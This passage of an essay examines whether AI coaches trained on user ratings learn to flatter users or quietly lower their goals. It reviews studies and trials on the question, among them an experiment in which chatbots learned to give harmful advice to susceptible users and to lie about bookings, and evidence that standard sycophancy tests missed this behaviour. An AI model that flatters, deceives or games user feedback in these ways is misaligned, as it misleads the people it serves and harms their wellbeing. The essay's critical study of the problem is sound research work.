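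The invented error messages ended with an instruction to the assistant not to suggest the purchase after an error, which may have made discouragement easier to learn. The instruction can't explain the whole effect, because it was also there before training, and the discouragement grew during training.

The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's desires changed. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming, because the assistant exploits the way people give ratings. They reserve feedback tampering for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences. A traveller who stays at home because of the weather may want to see New York as much as ever. Alice, who came to approve of her unhealthy diet, would be a case of tampering, but the experiment includes no case like hers. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training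 over up to ten, but the process was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. So they did not test whether a coach could learn to wear someone down over several weeks.

### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful advice even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The second was the filter, which they tried in several forms, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In counselling, the chatbot could still learn to encourage users by training on borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless.

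Standard tests for flattery didn't reveal the problem. One gives a model quiz questions and checks whether its answers change when the user hints at a preferred one. Another checks whether it praises a poem more warmly when the user claims to like it. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on these tests, and with 2% of users susceptible, the differences disappeared. Safety examples improved some of the scores without making the counselling safer. That is arguably worse than having no effect, since a developer might be reassured by the better scores.

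The behaviour could also spread from one task to another. A model trained only on advice about risky decisions went on to lie consistently about bookings, although nobody had rewarded it for lying about them. If a developer trains a general assistant on ratings from another use and then sells it as a coach, they can't assume that the training hasn't affected its coaching.

### The objection that nobody real was involved

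An obvious objection is that the users were simulated. The researchers told the simulator to reward bad advice, and training then produced it. In other tasks, the booking tool failed every time, and users who took a risk always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

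Their main reply relies on the 2% result. If a chatbot can learn to find and exploit a small minority of users, it doesn't matter that most people would rate it sensibly. They also argue that repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, which is hard to dispute given what it told the pharmacist. They cite a study by Wen and co-authors, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. They also found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

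This is a good reply to the claim that the simulated users were atypical. But the experiment still assumes that some people reward an assistant for helping them stay as they are, and researchers would have to ask real people to find out whether they do.

### What people reward

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery by an assistant, towards real people. Across 11 models, the assistants affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. If humans approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant they should take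 the rubbish home. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants still rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. The effects weren't limited to people who seem gullible, so the 2% in the counselling experiment looks low, at least for mild flattery.

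These experiments studied quarrels, not habits, so they don't show how much the walker would walk. But someone who feels partly to blame for a quarrel has a reason to apologise, and an assistant that removes that feeling may make an apology less likely. Soothing the walker's discontent could likewise make her less likely to take her evening walk. The flattering assistant was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, and a coach could similarly be kind to the walker about her day without ever mentioning the 8,000 steps.

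Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to coaching in *Substance over Style*. They interviewed 11 human coaches and then built five AI coaches from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two mostly asked questions, two asked questions but also made timely recommendations, and one went straight to advice. Each of 31 people talked to all five about a problem they chose, such as sleep or exercise, for a total of 155 conversations.

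Participants preferred the two coaches that combined questions with recommendations, and 67.7% ranked one of them first. The two question-only coaches did worst. One came first or second for 35.5% of participants, and the other for 3.2%. Participants broke off most conversations with the question-only coaches before a natural end, but did so in fewer than one in five conversations with the combined coaches.

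The researchers also found that satisfaction was higher when a coach helped people to understand their goals and to feel confident about changing. Setting specific, measurable goals made no detectable difference, and satisfaction was lower when the coach helped people to explore why they had the goal. That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to train a coach on ratings, because exploring the client's own reasons is central to motivational interviewing, and the walker specifically asked for help with wanting to walk.

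But Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the result came largely from one unpopular coach, which asked about motivation a great deal and did little else, so the study doesn't show that people dislike thinking about their reasons. A coach that keeps asking questions and never suggests anything is annoying whether or not it has explored your motivation, and some participants even praised this one's questions. Nobody checked whether participants later slept better or exercised more, so the less popular coaches might conceivably have been more effective. The study does show that ratings after a first conversation can push a developer away from part of what human coaches recommend.

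Replacing the users with an AI judge would not have solved the problem. On questions about motivational interviewing, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings had essentially no agreement with the human experts' ratings. The experts and the users agreed only weakly.

### When developers train on real ratings

Some developers have already trained assistants on ratings from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an attempt to increase the "Love" reactions that a chatbot received in production. The rate rose by as much as 28%, and the chatbot's tone became more positive. When the researchers optimised most aggressively, messages with a stylised "Bye!" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8% of turns, apparently because friendly endings attracted reactions. The researchers concluded that tricks like this put a hard limit on how strongly they could optimise for "Love" reactions.

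*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem in chatbots already in use. Its researchers trained a model to predict when users would press thumbs up. They found that people often ignored a clarifying question at the start of a conversation and rewarded the concrete answer that came later, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. People also tended to press the button at the end, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor scored flattery highly too. After a failed experiment, the researchers stopped optimising directly for these predictions and used them only as one score among several when choosing between replies.

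The preference for answers over questions matters for coaching because users tend not to reward questions such as what stopped the walker from going out.

In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. As *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts, OpenAI traced the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

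That evidence comes from a deployed assistant with real users, so it partly makes up for the limits of the simulations. But it is the developer's own explanation of a single failure. Flattery is also closely related to the satisfaction shortcut but not the same, since a model can praise every idea and still leave the walker's target at 8,000, or persuade her to lower it to 4,000 without flattering her.

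### Flattery without training on ratings

Researchers disagree about whether ratings are the only cause of the shortcut. If they were, a developer could avoid it by not training on ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flattery often increases when developers train on human preferences. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes training on ratings. If the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, tends to score agreement above correctness, training will push the assistant toward agreement. The paper measured this tendency for various models and datasets, and found that it predicted whether flattery would rise or fall.

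*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three openly published model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Flattery seemed to arise mainly before preference training, while the models were learning to predict ordinary text and then to imitate example answers.

Both could be right, since one stage of training can amplify what another started. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes other research on 17 models in which alignment tuning increased flattery, while greater size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. The early-origin result is more troublesome for a coach's developer because it suggests that a company could ignore every thumbs-up from users and still start with a model that is too ready to agree.

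### Ten rounds of pushback

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests whether newer models hold on to a user's goal when the user argues against it. It introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios written by GPT-4o. Each scenario gives a person a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. For example, someone might want to stick to a budget but also want reasons to buy something today.

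The paper tests nine models, but its goal conversations used only Qwen3 235B, which played both the adviser and the user. The adviser received the user's situation, the facts the user was unaware of, a list of reasons why honest advice would help, and a list of reasons why an agreeable answer was tempting, such as better reviews. For ten rounds, the simulated user resisted anything that took effort, asked for shortcuts and played down the difficulties. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each adviser reply still served the user's goal or followed the user's preference instead.

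The adviser gave way more as the conversation went on. In Kelley and Riedl's statistical model, the coefficient for each round was 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of giving way by about 1.4. From the first round to the tenth, that compounds to a factor of about 23. What this means in practice depends on where the adviser starts. If it gave way in 1% of conversations in the first round, it would do so in about 19% by the tenth. If it started at 20%, it would reach about 85%. (These starting points are only illustrations.)

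Telling the adviser about the user's age, circumstances and personality made no significant difference by itself. But when users drew on their own lives in every argument, the odds of the adviser giving way were about 4.6 times as high (a coefficient of 1.53). The walker would argue like this without trying. She would tell her coach about her shifts, her mother's illness and the dark road outside her house, rather than make a general case against 8,000 steps.

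The benchmark comes closest to testing the forms of the shortcut in which an assistant lowers the target or loosens the standard under pressure from the user. The judge counted an answer as giving way if it offered an easier alternative that undermined the goal, or stopped urging the difficult steps that the goal required. The walker's coach would be doing something quite similar if it agreed to 4,000 steps.

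The benchmark is still quite different from coaching. The adviser was told to give a balanced answer that considered both the goal and the user's immediate concerns, so some compromise was to be expected. The simulated user pushed back because the experimenters told it to, and never had a good reason to revise the goal, such as an injury. A coach that learned only to resist pushback would handle an injured user badly. An AI model judged only the conversation, so the benchmark can't show whether anyone would have changed a habit.

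Other results in the same paper are more encouraging. When all nine models answered 250 questions asking for personal advice, adding a profile of the user made the answers warmer and more tentative, but also more willing to challenge the user's framing of the problem. In comparisons between a personalised answer and a generic one, the judge picked the personalised answer as more accepting of the user's framing only 26.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In debates, however, a profile made the models more open to the user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl think this is because models behave more independently as advisers and more accommodatingly as peers. A coach is supposed to be a bit of both, so the partnership that Jörke and colleagues' coaches recommended may make a model more accommodating, although none of these experiments tested a model in that mixed role.

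### Better practice and worse exams

Most of this evidence concerns what assistants say and how people rate them, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured what users could do afterwards. It reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, some used a version designed to protect learning, which gave hints instead of simply supplying the answer, and the rest had no AI.

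The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and the students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving tutor largely avoided this disadvantage, but their advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

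A student who wants to get better at mathematics usually wants to be able to do it alone. The practice scores automatically loosened that standard by counting a problem as solved even when the chatbot had solved it. The exam was an outside measure, one that the assistant could neither set nor persuade the student to adopt. Without the exam, a developer comparing practice scores would have concluded that both the chatbot and the tutor worked well, and that the tutor worked more than twice as well.

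Nobody had trained the chatbot on those students' satisfaction, so Bastani and colleagues didn't observe an assistant learning the shortcut. The ordinary chatbot did what the students asked, which was often to give them the answer. Their experiment, with real people and a real product, shows that a satisfaction signal such as the share of problems completed can rise while users move further from the change they requested. It also suggests that developers can prevent much of the damage through design.

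There is no comparable evidence about commercial coaches for exercise, diet or addiction. The flattering GPT-4o was a general assistant, Srinivas and colleagues tested prototypes for a single session, and Kelley and Riedl had one model talk to itself. Williams and colleagues noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. That is suggestive, but we can't tell from a few notorious conversations whether optimising for feedback caused them. To find out whether a commercial coach takes the shortcut, someone would need to record what its users wanted at the start, then check months later what they are doing and what the app now gives as their goal.

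## What have trials of AI coaches found?

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested a prototype exercise app with a language-model coach called Beebo. One group used the app with the coach, and another used it without. After four weeks, the people with the coach were more satisfied with how active they were and more inclined to believe they were doing enough for their health. But their watch data did not show that they had become more active than the people without it.

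A coach that took the satisfaction shortcut would produce results like these, and so would a good coach whose users had changed their attitudes but not yet their routines.

### One app, with and without Beebo

The 54 participants owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, got little or moderate exercise, and were at least thinking about getting more. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to the full app and 28 to the version without a language model. They ran the trial in May and June 2025 and paid participants between $126 and $250. Beebo used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, several months before the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. The researchers shaped Beebo's behaviour with written instructions and did not train it on anyone's ratings.

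Both groups made a plan each week, received reminders, and had a lock-screen garden where a flower grew as they completed the plan. The control group chose activities from a menu. The coached group talked the plan over with Beebo, could ask for changes at any time, and had a weekly check-in. If someone completed a plan, Beebo offered praise and might suggest a slightly harder one. If not, it suggested changes such as simpler activities or different times. The researchers also told it to suggest adjusting any plan that looked too ambitious.

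This is ordinary coaching practice, and someone who missed every session last week probably needs a different plan. But it means the flower tracked progress towards a target that Beebo had helped to set and could help to lower. Beebo also didn't set anyone a daily number of steps or minutes, because the counselling programme it followed doesn't use such general targets.

| Measure | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
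|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own activity (five-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Belief that own activity is adequate for health (five-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Finding exercise enjoyable (five-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Motivation to adopt a healthier lifestyle (five-point scale) | +0.04 | +0.36 |
| Steps per day | +994 | +1,648 |
| Share getting 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
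| Planned exercise time completed | 87% | 83% |

### More satisfied, but no more active

The less flattering reading is that Beebo made people feel better about roughly the amount of exercise they would have done anyway. Both groups walked more than before the trial, but in the researchers' main model the coached group's gain was 692 steps a day smaller than the control group's. The standard error was 432, giving a 95% range from about 1,540 fewer steps to about 150 more. The difference isn't statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the extra satisfaction came from extra walking. Self-reported activity also rose by almost the same amount in both groups.

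The interviews suggest where some of the extra satisfaction came from. One participant started out thinking "I don't do a lot", but came to count gardening as exercise and described growing a little more confident each day. Coached participants also said they were easier on themselves when they missed an activity.

Counting gardening as exercise corrects an overly narrow definition for some people but loosens the standard for others, such as the walker. Satisfaction ratings rise in both cases, so researchers can't use them to tell which has happened.

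Some participants thought Beebo was too easy on them. One complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another felt that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work", because it kept asking if they wanted to do less. Others were glad of the restraint. One, who had completed everything in the first week and wanted to add strength training, was relieved when Beebo suggested staying at three days. Another participant added stretching at Beebo's suggestion, so not all of its revisions made plans easier.

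The plan completion rates are weak evidence of which of these experiences was typical, because they also rise when a plan gets easier. Participants with Beebo edited their plans an average of 6.9 times a week, compared with 5.6 in the control group, but the count doesn't distinguish moving a walk to another day from shortening it.

Beebo did not appear to strengthen people's desire to exercise. Motivation to adopt a healthier lifestyle barely changed in the coached group, from 3.69 to 3.73, but rose from 3.32 to 3.68 in the control group. Daily ratings of commitment to one's activity goal fell by about 0.2 points over the month with Beebo and stayed level without it. Perhaps people who felt they were doing enough saw less reason to change. But the coached group began with higher motivation and the two groups finished almost level, so the control group may have had more room to rise.

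### Attitudes before habits

Jörke and colleagues interpret the results more hopefully. They draw on the transtheoretical model, which divides a change of habit into stages, from not considering it to keeping it up, and treats changes in attitude as especially important in the early stages. Of the 54 participants, 45 were still thinking about exercising more or preparing to. A coach that convinces such people that exercise is worthwhile and within their reach may have helped them before their step counts rise.

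James Landay, one of the senior researchers, told Stanford HAI that the study design also made it hard for Beebo to show an added benefit, because both groups had the garden display, which had been effective in his team's earlier studies. The interviews support this. People in both groups mostly credited the plan, the garden and the reminders with keeping them to their exercise, and those with Beebo valued it more for help with changing their plans when something came up. When it rained, for example, one participant worked out with Beebo that they could walk around a shop instead.

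Changes in attitude also matter to the walker, since she asked to want to walk. One participant went from thinking that working out "sucks" to looking forward to it, which is the kind of change the walker requested and one that a pedometer would not detect. On average, though, people's enjoyment of exercise rose only slightly more with Beebo than without it (0.33 points against 0.22). The differences were larger in how satisfied people were with their activity and how adequate they believed it was, neither of which the walker had asked to change.

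The best behavioural evidence for the hopeful reading is that the coached group kept up its activity better than the control group, whose activity rose more at first but then fell faster. Each week, the difference in daily steps shifted in the coached group's favour by an estimated 229 steps, with a standard error of 137. This isn't statistically significant either, but it affects how we should read the deficit of 692 steps.

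Jörke and colleagues present that deficit as the difference in average change over the trial. But the formula in their supplement numbers the weeks from 1 to 4 and gives the groups separate weekly trends. If they fitted it as printed, −692 is the gap at an imaginary week 0, before any of the weekly catching up. The estimated gap would then be −463 steps in week 1, −234 in week 2, about zero in week 3 and +224 in week 4. That averages −120 steps a day, which is a couple of minutes' walking. (The separate gains of 994 and 1,648 steps come from similar formulas, so they would also describe the start of the trial better than the whole month.)

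By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the coached group did about as well as the control group overall and may have been ahead by the end. This gives some support to the hopeful interpretation, but we can't infer much about week twelve from a straight line through four weeks.

The share of people meeting the guideline of 150 minutes of exercise a week also rose more in the coached group, by 43 percentage points compared with 30 in the other group. But the researchers had enough data on exercise time from only 36 people. If the percentages describe those 36, as seems likely, the difference between the groups amounts to two or three people.

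### What the trial could not measure

The researchers designed the study mainly to learn how people used the app. With 54 participants, they could expect to detect only a fairly large difference between the groups. They calculate that they would have needed at least 352 people to detect a small effect of the kind common in health apps.

The improvement in mindset is uncertain, as is the effect on steps. The researchers did not test the survey results for significance because they had collected so many without firm predictions. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.9 for the 0.39-point difference in satisfaction, and about 0 to 0.9 for the difference in belief in adequacy. Since the before-and-after surveys covered about forty measures, chance alone would probably produce one or two differences as clear as the one in belief in adequacy.

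It is also unclear whether the app caused the rise in steps in both groups. The participants were paid volunteers, and all of them had some version of the app. The researchers compared May and June with the three months before, so better weather might account for part of the increase. These factors make it hard to say how much either version helped, though they don't bias the comparison between the groups.

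The results don't measure people against their original goals, which is the larger gap for the question of the shortcut. Beebo asked people about their long-term goals in the first conversation, but the analysis compares their activity with their own past activity and with a public guideline. Someone who had hoped to run five kilometres and ended the month content with two short walks a week would count as a success on the satisfaction question, and perhaps on the step count too.

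Jörke and colleagues call for a trial with hundreds of people over several months to a year. If their hopeful reading is right, the coached group would start taking more steps than the comparison group as the new attitudes took effect. But if Beebo had mostly made people easier to satisfy, they could stay content all year without taking more steps than the comparison group.

### Does it help to believe you do enough?

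Some psychologists think that people's belief that they are active enough can improve their health by itself. If so, a coach that encouraged this belief would do some good even if its user didn't walk any more than before.

*Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) calls such a belief an activity adequacy mindset and reviews the earlier evidence. In one experiment, researchers told hotel room attendants, who had not thought of themselves as active, that their work satisfied exercise guidelines. A month later the attendants had lower weight, body fat and blood pressure than a comparison group. In three national surveys, people who considered themselves less active than others their age had up to a 72% higher risk of death over the next 21 years, even after researchers adjusted for their actual activity levels.

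The survey result may have other explanations. For example, people who feel less active than their peers may have noticed an illness that an activity questionnaire misses. The hotel experiment is more convincing on this point, but one later attempt to improve people's mindsets about exercise failed to change them, and another had no effect on the health of healthy adolescents. The attendants were also meeting the guidelines when the researchers told them so, whereas a coach that told the walker the same about her 4,000 steps might be wrong.

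Zahrt and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving some people false step counts. They lent Apple Watches to 162 adults for five weeks and hid the count for the first week. After that, one group saw the true number, one saw a number 40% too low, and one saw a number 40% too high, so someone who had walked 7,000 steps would see 7,000, 4,200 or 9,800. A fourth group saw the true number and also watched short videos about how such mindsets work. The researchers asked this group to notice everyday activities such as housework, count them as exercise and celebrate them.

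People who saw step counts that were too low came to think their activity was less adequate. Compared with the group that saw true counts, they also had lower self-esteem, poorer mental health and a worse diet, and their blood pressure and resting heart rate rose. Their actual steps stayed the same. So falsely telling people that they are falling short seems to do them some harm without getting them to walk more.

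People who saw step counts inflated by 40% felt no better about their activity than people who saw accurate counts, and most of their other results did not differ either. The researchers suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may look much the same to people who have heard that they should aim for 10,000, whereas 4,200 looks low. They had expected more of an effect in this group, so a coach can't be sure that exaggerating will cheer someone up.

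In the group given the videos and exercises, people's belief that they were active enough rose by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, about twice as much as in the group that saw only true step counts. They also reported managing everyday tasks more easily than the other group did. Their self-esteem and blood pressure did not improve, and their step count stayed level.

These results are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Six of the 17 outcomes other than mindset differed significantly between the people who saw low counts and those who saw true ones. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the two physiological results were only just significant, and they fit the theory poorly. Resting heart rate rose by 3.9 beats a minute in the group with low counts, but also by 3.6 in the group with high counts, whose mindset had not got worse.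 Average blood pressure rose slightly even in the group that had learned to think better of its activity, and in every other group except the one that saw true counts and nothing else. The effects on diet and self-esteem seem easier to believe.

A coach may be able to make users feel better without inflating their step counts, by truthfully pointing out that activities like carrying shopping upstairs count as exercise. But the participants already averaged about 7,000 steps a day, well above the American average of about 4,800, so they had more reason than most people to feel that they did enough.

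None of the four groups walked detectably more. Zahrt and colleagues point out that feeling adequate could strengthen someone's commitment to exercise or make them complacent. The two effects might have cancelled out, or there may have been no effect on walking at all. The experiment doesn't support the hope that Beebo's users would walk more because they had come to think well of the walking they already did. A better mindset would be worth having if it improved the walker's diet or mood, even though she would still be walking 4,000 steps.

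### Judging a coach by blood tests and scales

Some researchers judge a coach mainly by what people think of the conversation. In *A Behavioral Science-Informed Agentic Workflow for Personalized Nutrition Coaching*, Yang, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a coach for people with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. They had 16 people talk to a gentle version and an assertive one, and kept the gentle one because participants preferred it. Of the six people who then tried the finished coach, five agreed that it had helped them see what was stopping them from being healthier, and all six strongly agreed that its advice felt personal.

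Those are sensible things to ask about an early prototype, but they only cover the conversation, and the six people might have gone home and eaten exactly as before. Yang and colleagues had no way of finding out whether the assertive version would have changed more diets.

A trial of an AI-led diabetes prevention programme used much stricter criteria. It enrolled 368 overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. The researchers referred half to a year-long programme with trained human coaches, and the other half to an app and a connected bathroom scale (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, 2025). The app gave personal recommendations, lessons and reminders that adapted to the user, with no human coach (*User Engagement and Feature Preferences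 in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*).

The researchers combined weight, activity and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, a participant could succeed in one of three ways:

- losing at least 5% of their weight, with HbA1c below 6.5%
- losing at least 4% and also being active enough
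- lowering their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

After 12 months, 31.7% of the people referred to the AI programme (about 58 people) had succeeded, compared with 31.9% of those referred to human coaches (about 59).

Mathioudakis and colleagues concluded that the AI programme was non-inferior to human coaching, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance. The data are consistent with it being up to 8.2 percentage points worse. About two thirds of each group missed the goal, so doing as well as a human coach is a more modest achievement than it sounds.

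The blood test is an outside measure, like the Turkish students' exam, and an app can't lower anyone's HbA1c through conversation alone. The trial is therefore much better evidence than Bloom that an automated coach can help people change. The test doesn't perfectly match what each person wanted, since the researchers chose the thresholds. Someone who joined hoping to enjoy cooking vegetables might have succeeded by the blood test and still been disappointed.

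An easier measure could also have given a misleading result in this trial. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of 11 studies, reports that people referred to the AI programme were more likely to start it and to complete it, and had a higher median level of activity. A developer who scored the two programmes on completion would have judged the AI programme better, although the two did equally well on the combined clinical goal.

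One possible explanation is that the app was easier to start but less effective for those who did. The comparison can't confirm this, because the people who chose to start one programme may have differed from those who chose the other. The tie is the relevant result for a health service deciding where to refer patients, but it doesn't show which programme would work better for someone who has already decided to start.

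Patients seem to have found the AI coach less satisfying than a human coach, though it may have helped them about as much. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* describes a follow-up study by Lalani and co-authors, and stresses how much patients continued to value a relationship with a human coach.

The diabetes trial compared two programmes and had no group without a programme, so it relies on earlier evidence that the human programme works. A trial of Alive-PD, an older automated programme, compared it with usual care. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that Alive-PD's algorithms set weekly goals for diet, exercise and weight, and gave feedback on what people reported doing. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and 0.18 with usual care, and people in the programme also lost more weight. The difference in HbA1c is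 small, and without a control group the researchers would have credited the programme with the whole 0.26-point fall.

In a 12-week experiment, *NudgeRank* (2024) tested a system that chose short health messages for each person and sent 1.12 million of them. Among the less active participants, those who received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, 6% more than the 2,909 averaged by those who did not. Both groups had averaged about 3,150 at the start, so the messages seem to have slowed a decline. Anyone who compared only the start and the finish would have concluded that the messages did nothing or made things worse.

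Recipients opened 13% of the messages and rated 12% of those useful, or about 1.5% of everything the system sent. "Useful" ratings outnumbered "not useful" ratings six to one, but that ratio leaves out the messages nobody rated. The gain of 179 steps a day is less impressive but much more informative, because it includes the people who ignored the messages.

However, the systems in these better-measured trials are not much like Beebo. Jennings (2025) notes in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching* that the diabetes trial began in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its app adapted its reminders and recommendations, and Alive-PD relied on tailored emails and web pages. Neither could discuss at length whether a goal was realistic. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* found only two small studies of chatbots that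 might be able to, and these looked mainly at how much people used the chatbots and how useful they found them.

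## When is a lower goal the right help?

About two thirds of the people in the diabetes trial missed its goal, whether an app or a human coached them. A coach that only repeated the original target would be little use to people like them. If the walker misses her 8,000-step target every day for a month, she may well stop opening the app, and then the coach can't help her. A lower target might keep her walking, or spare her months of effort on something she can't do. So a coach that cuts her target isn't necessarily taking the satisfaction shortcut. There is a fair amount of research on when cutting a target helps.

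### Targets that follow the user

*An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) tested resetting a person's step target every day. The researchers reasoned that 10,000 steps is too high a target for someone who walks 3,000, and that even a target rising by 250 steps a week doesn't adjust for illness or a holiday. They based the method on shaping, in which a trainer rewards behaviour as it gets gradually closer to the final goal.

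The program ranks the person's last nine daily counts from lowest to highest and sets the next day's target at a chosen percentile. Adams and colleagues chose the 60th, which with nine counts is the sixth lowest. The next day, the newest count replaces the oldest and the program ranks them again.

Suppose the walker's last nine daily step counts, oldest first, were 3,900, 4,500, 3,200, 5,200, 4,200, 2,900, 4,900, 3,700 and 3,500. In order of size, they are 2,900, 3,200, 3,500, 3,700, 3,900, **4,200**, 4,500, 4,900 and 5,200. Her target for tomorrow is the sixth number, 4,200. It should be within her ability, because it is only a little above her average of 4,000 and she reached it on four of the nine days. If she walks 4,400 steps tomorrow, the oldest count, 3,900, drops out and her next target is 4,400.

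The same rule also works in the other direction. Suppose she has a dull week instead and walks 3,000 steps every day:

| Day | Target | Steps | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 3,000 | No |
| 2 | 4,200 | 3,000 | No |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3,000 | No |
| 4 | 3,700 | 3,000 | No |
| 5 | 3,500 | 3,000 | No |
| 6 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| 7 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

On the sixth day, she walks no further than on the first, and the program congratulates her. Her target fell because she eased off, not because anyone decided to give her an easier one.

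This makes the share of targets met almost useless as a measure of progress. If her counts vary from day to day without any trend, a new count is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions below, between or above the previous nine. Four of those positions are above the sixth-lowest count, so she will meet her target about 40% of the time, whether she averages 4,000 steps or 9,000. This is why Adams and colleagues expected participants to meet about 40% of their targets.

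But the trials judged participants by their step counts, not by how many targets they met. Researchers told every participant that the ultimate aim was 10,000 steps on at least five days a week. That goal stayed the same even though the daily target could go up or down.

### Do moving targets work better than fixed ones?

The 2013 trial was a six-month pilot with 20 inactive, overweight adults. Those with adaptive targets increased their walking by 2,728 steps a day, compared with 1,598 for those with a fixed target of 10,000. However, the adaptive group also received praise and a dollar's credit each time they met a target, while the others earned gift cards for uploading their data. The better result could have come from the targets, the rewards or both.

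*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) separated the effects of goal type and financial incentives in a four-month study of 96 people. Half had adaptive targets and half had a fixed target of 10,000 steps a day. Within each half, some earned a dollar for each day they met their target, and the rest received monthly payments for taking part.

Adams and colleagues report that people with a fixed target at first increased their walking by 2,630 steps a day, compared with 2,149 for the adaptive group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .095). The fixed group's daily count then fell by 18.3 steps each day, while the adaptive group's fell by 7.7. By day 110, the adaptive group was walking 1,030 more steps a day than the fixed group.

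The paper describes the 2,630 and 2,149 as average increases over the whole intervention, but they fit its other figures only if they are the increases at the start. Subtracting 110 days of decline leaves the fixed group 617 steps above its level before the trial and the adaptive group 1,302 above, a difference of 685. The adaptive group had also walked 340 steps more before the trial, which brings the difference to 1,025, almost exactly the reported gap of 1,030. If this is right, the adaptive targets were responsible for about two thirds of that gap. Averaged over the four months, the two groups gained nearly the same amount, about 1,610 steps with the fixed target and 1,720 with the adaptive ones.

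A hard target seems to produce a burst of effort, while an adaptive target seems to produce a smaller increase that lasts longer. The type of reward may have mattered more than the type of target. People who earned a dollar the same day increased their walking by 746 steps more than people who received monthly payments, a statistically significant difference.

A later trial gave 500 adults in the Phoenix area activity monitors for a year. Marc Adams says in ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022) that the group with adaptive targets and immediate rewards did best. That supports using the two together, but it doesn't show how much the targets contributed by themselves.

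These results are reasonable evidence that lowering a target isn't always a failure, but weaker evidence that it is enough for targets to follow the user's recent behaviour. On average, both groups in the four-month trial walked less and less as it went on, so the adaptive group's targets must have fallen too. Over a long enough period, a target that only follows recent behaviour could let a walker slip gradually back to where she began, while the coach congratulates her about as often as before.

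### Giving up a goal and taking up another

An adaptive target assumes that the long-term goal is still worth pursuing. Some goals aren't, because the person can no longer reach them. People can then withdraw effort and commitment from the goal, and they can take up a new one. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his co-authors call the first goal disengagement and the second goal reengagement.

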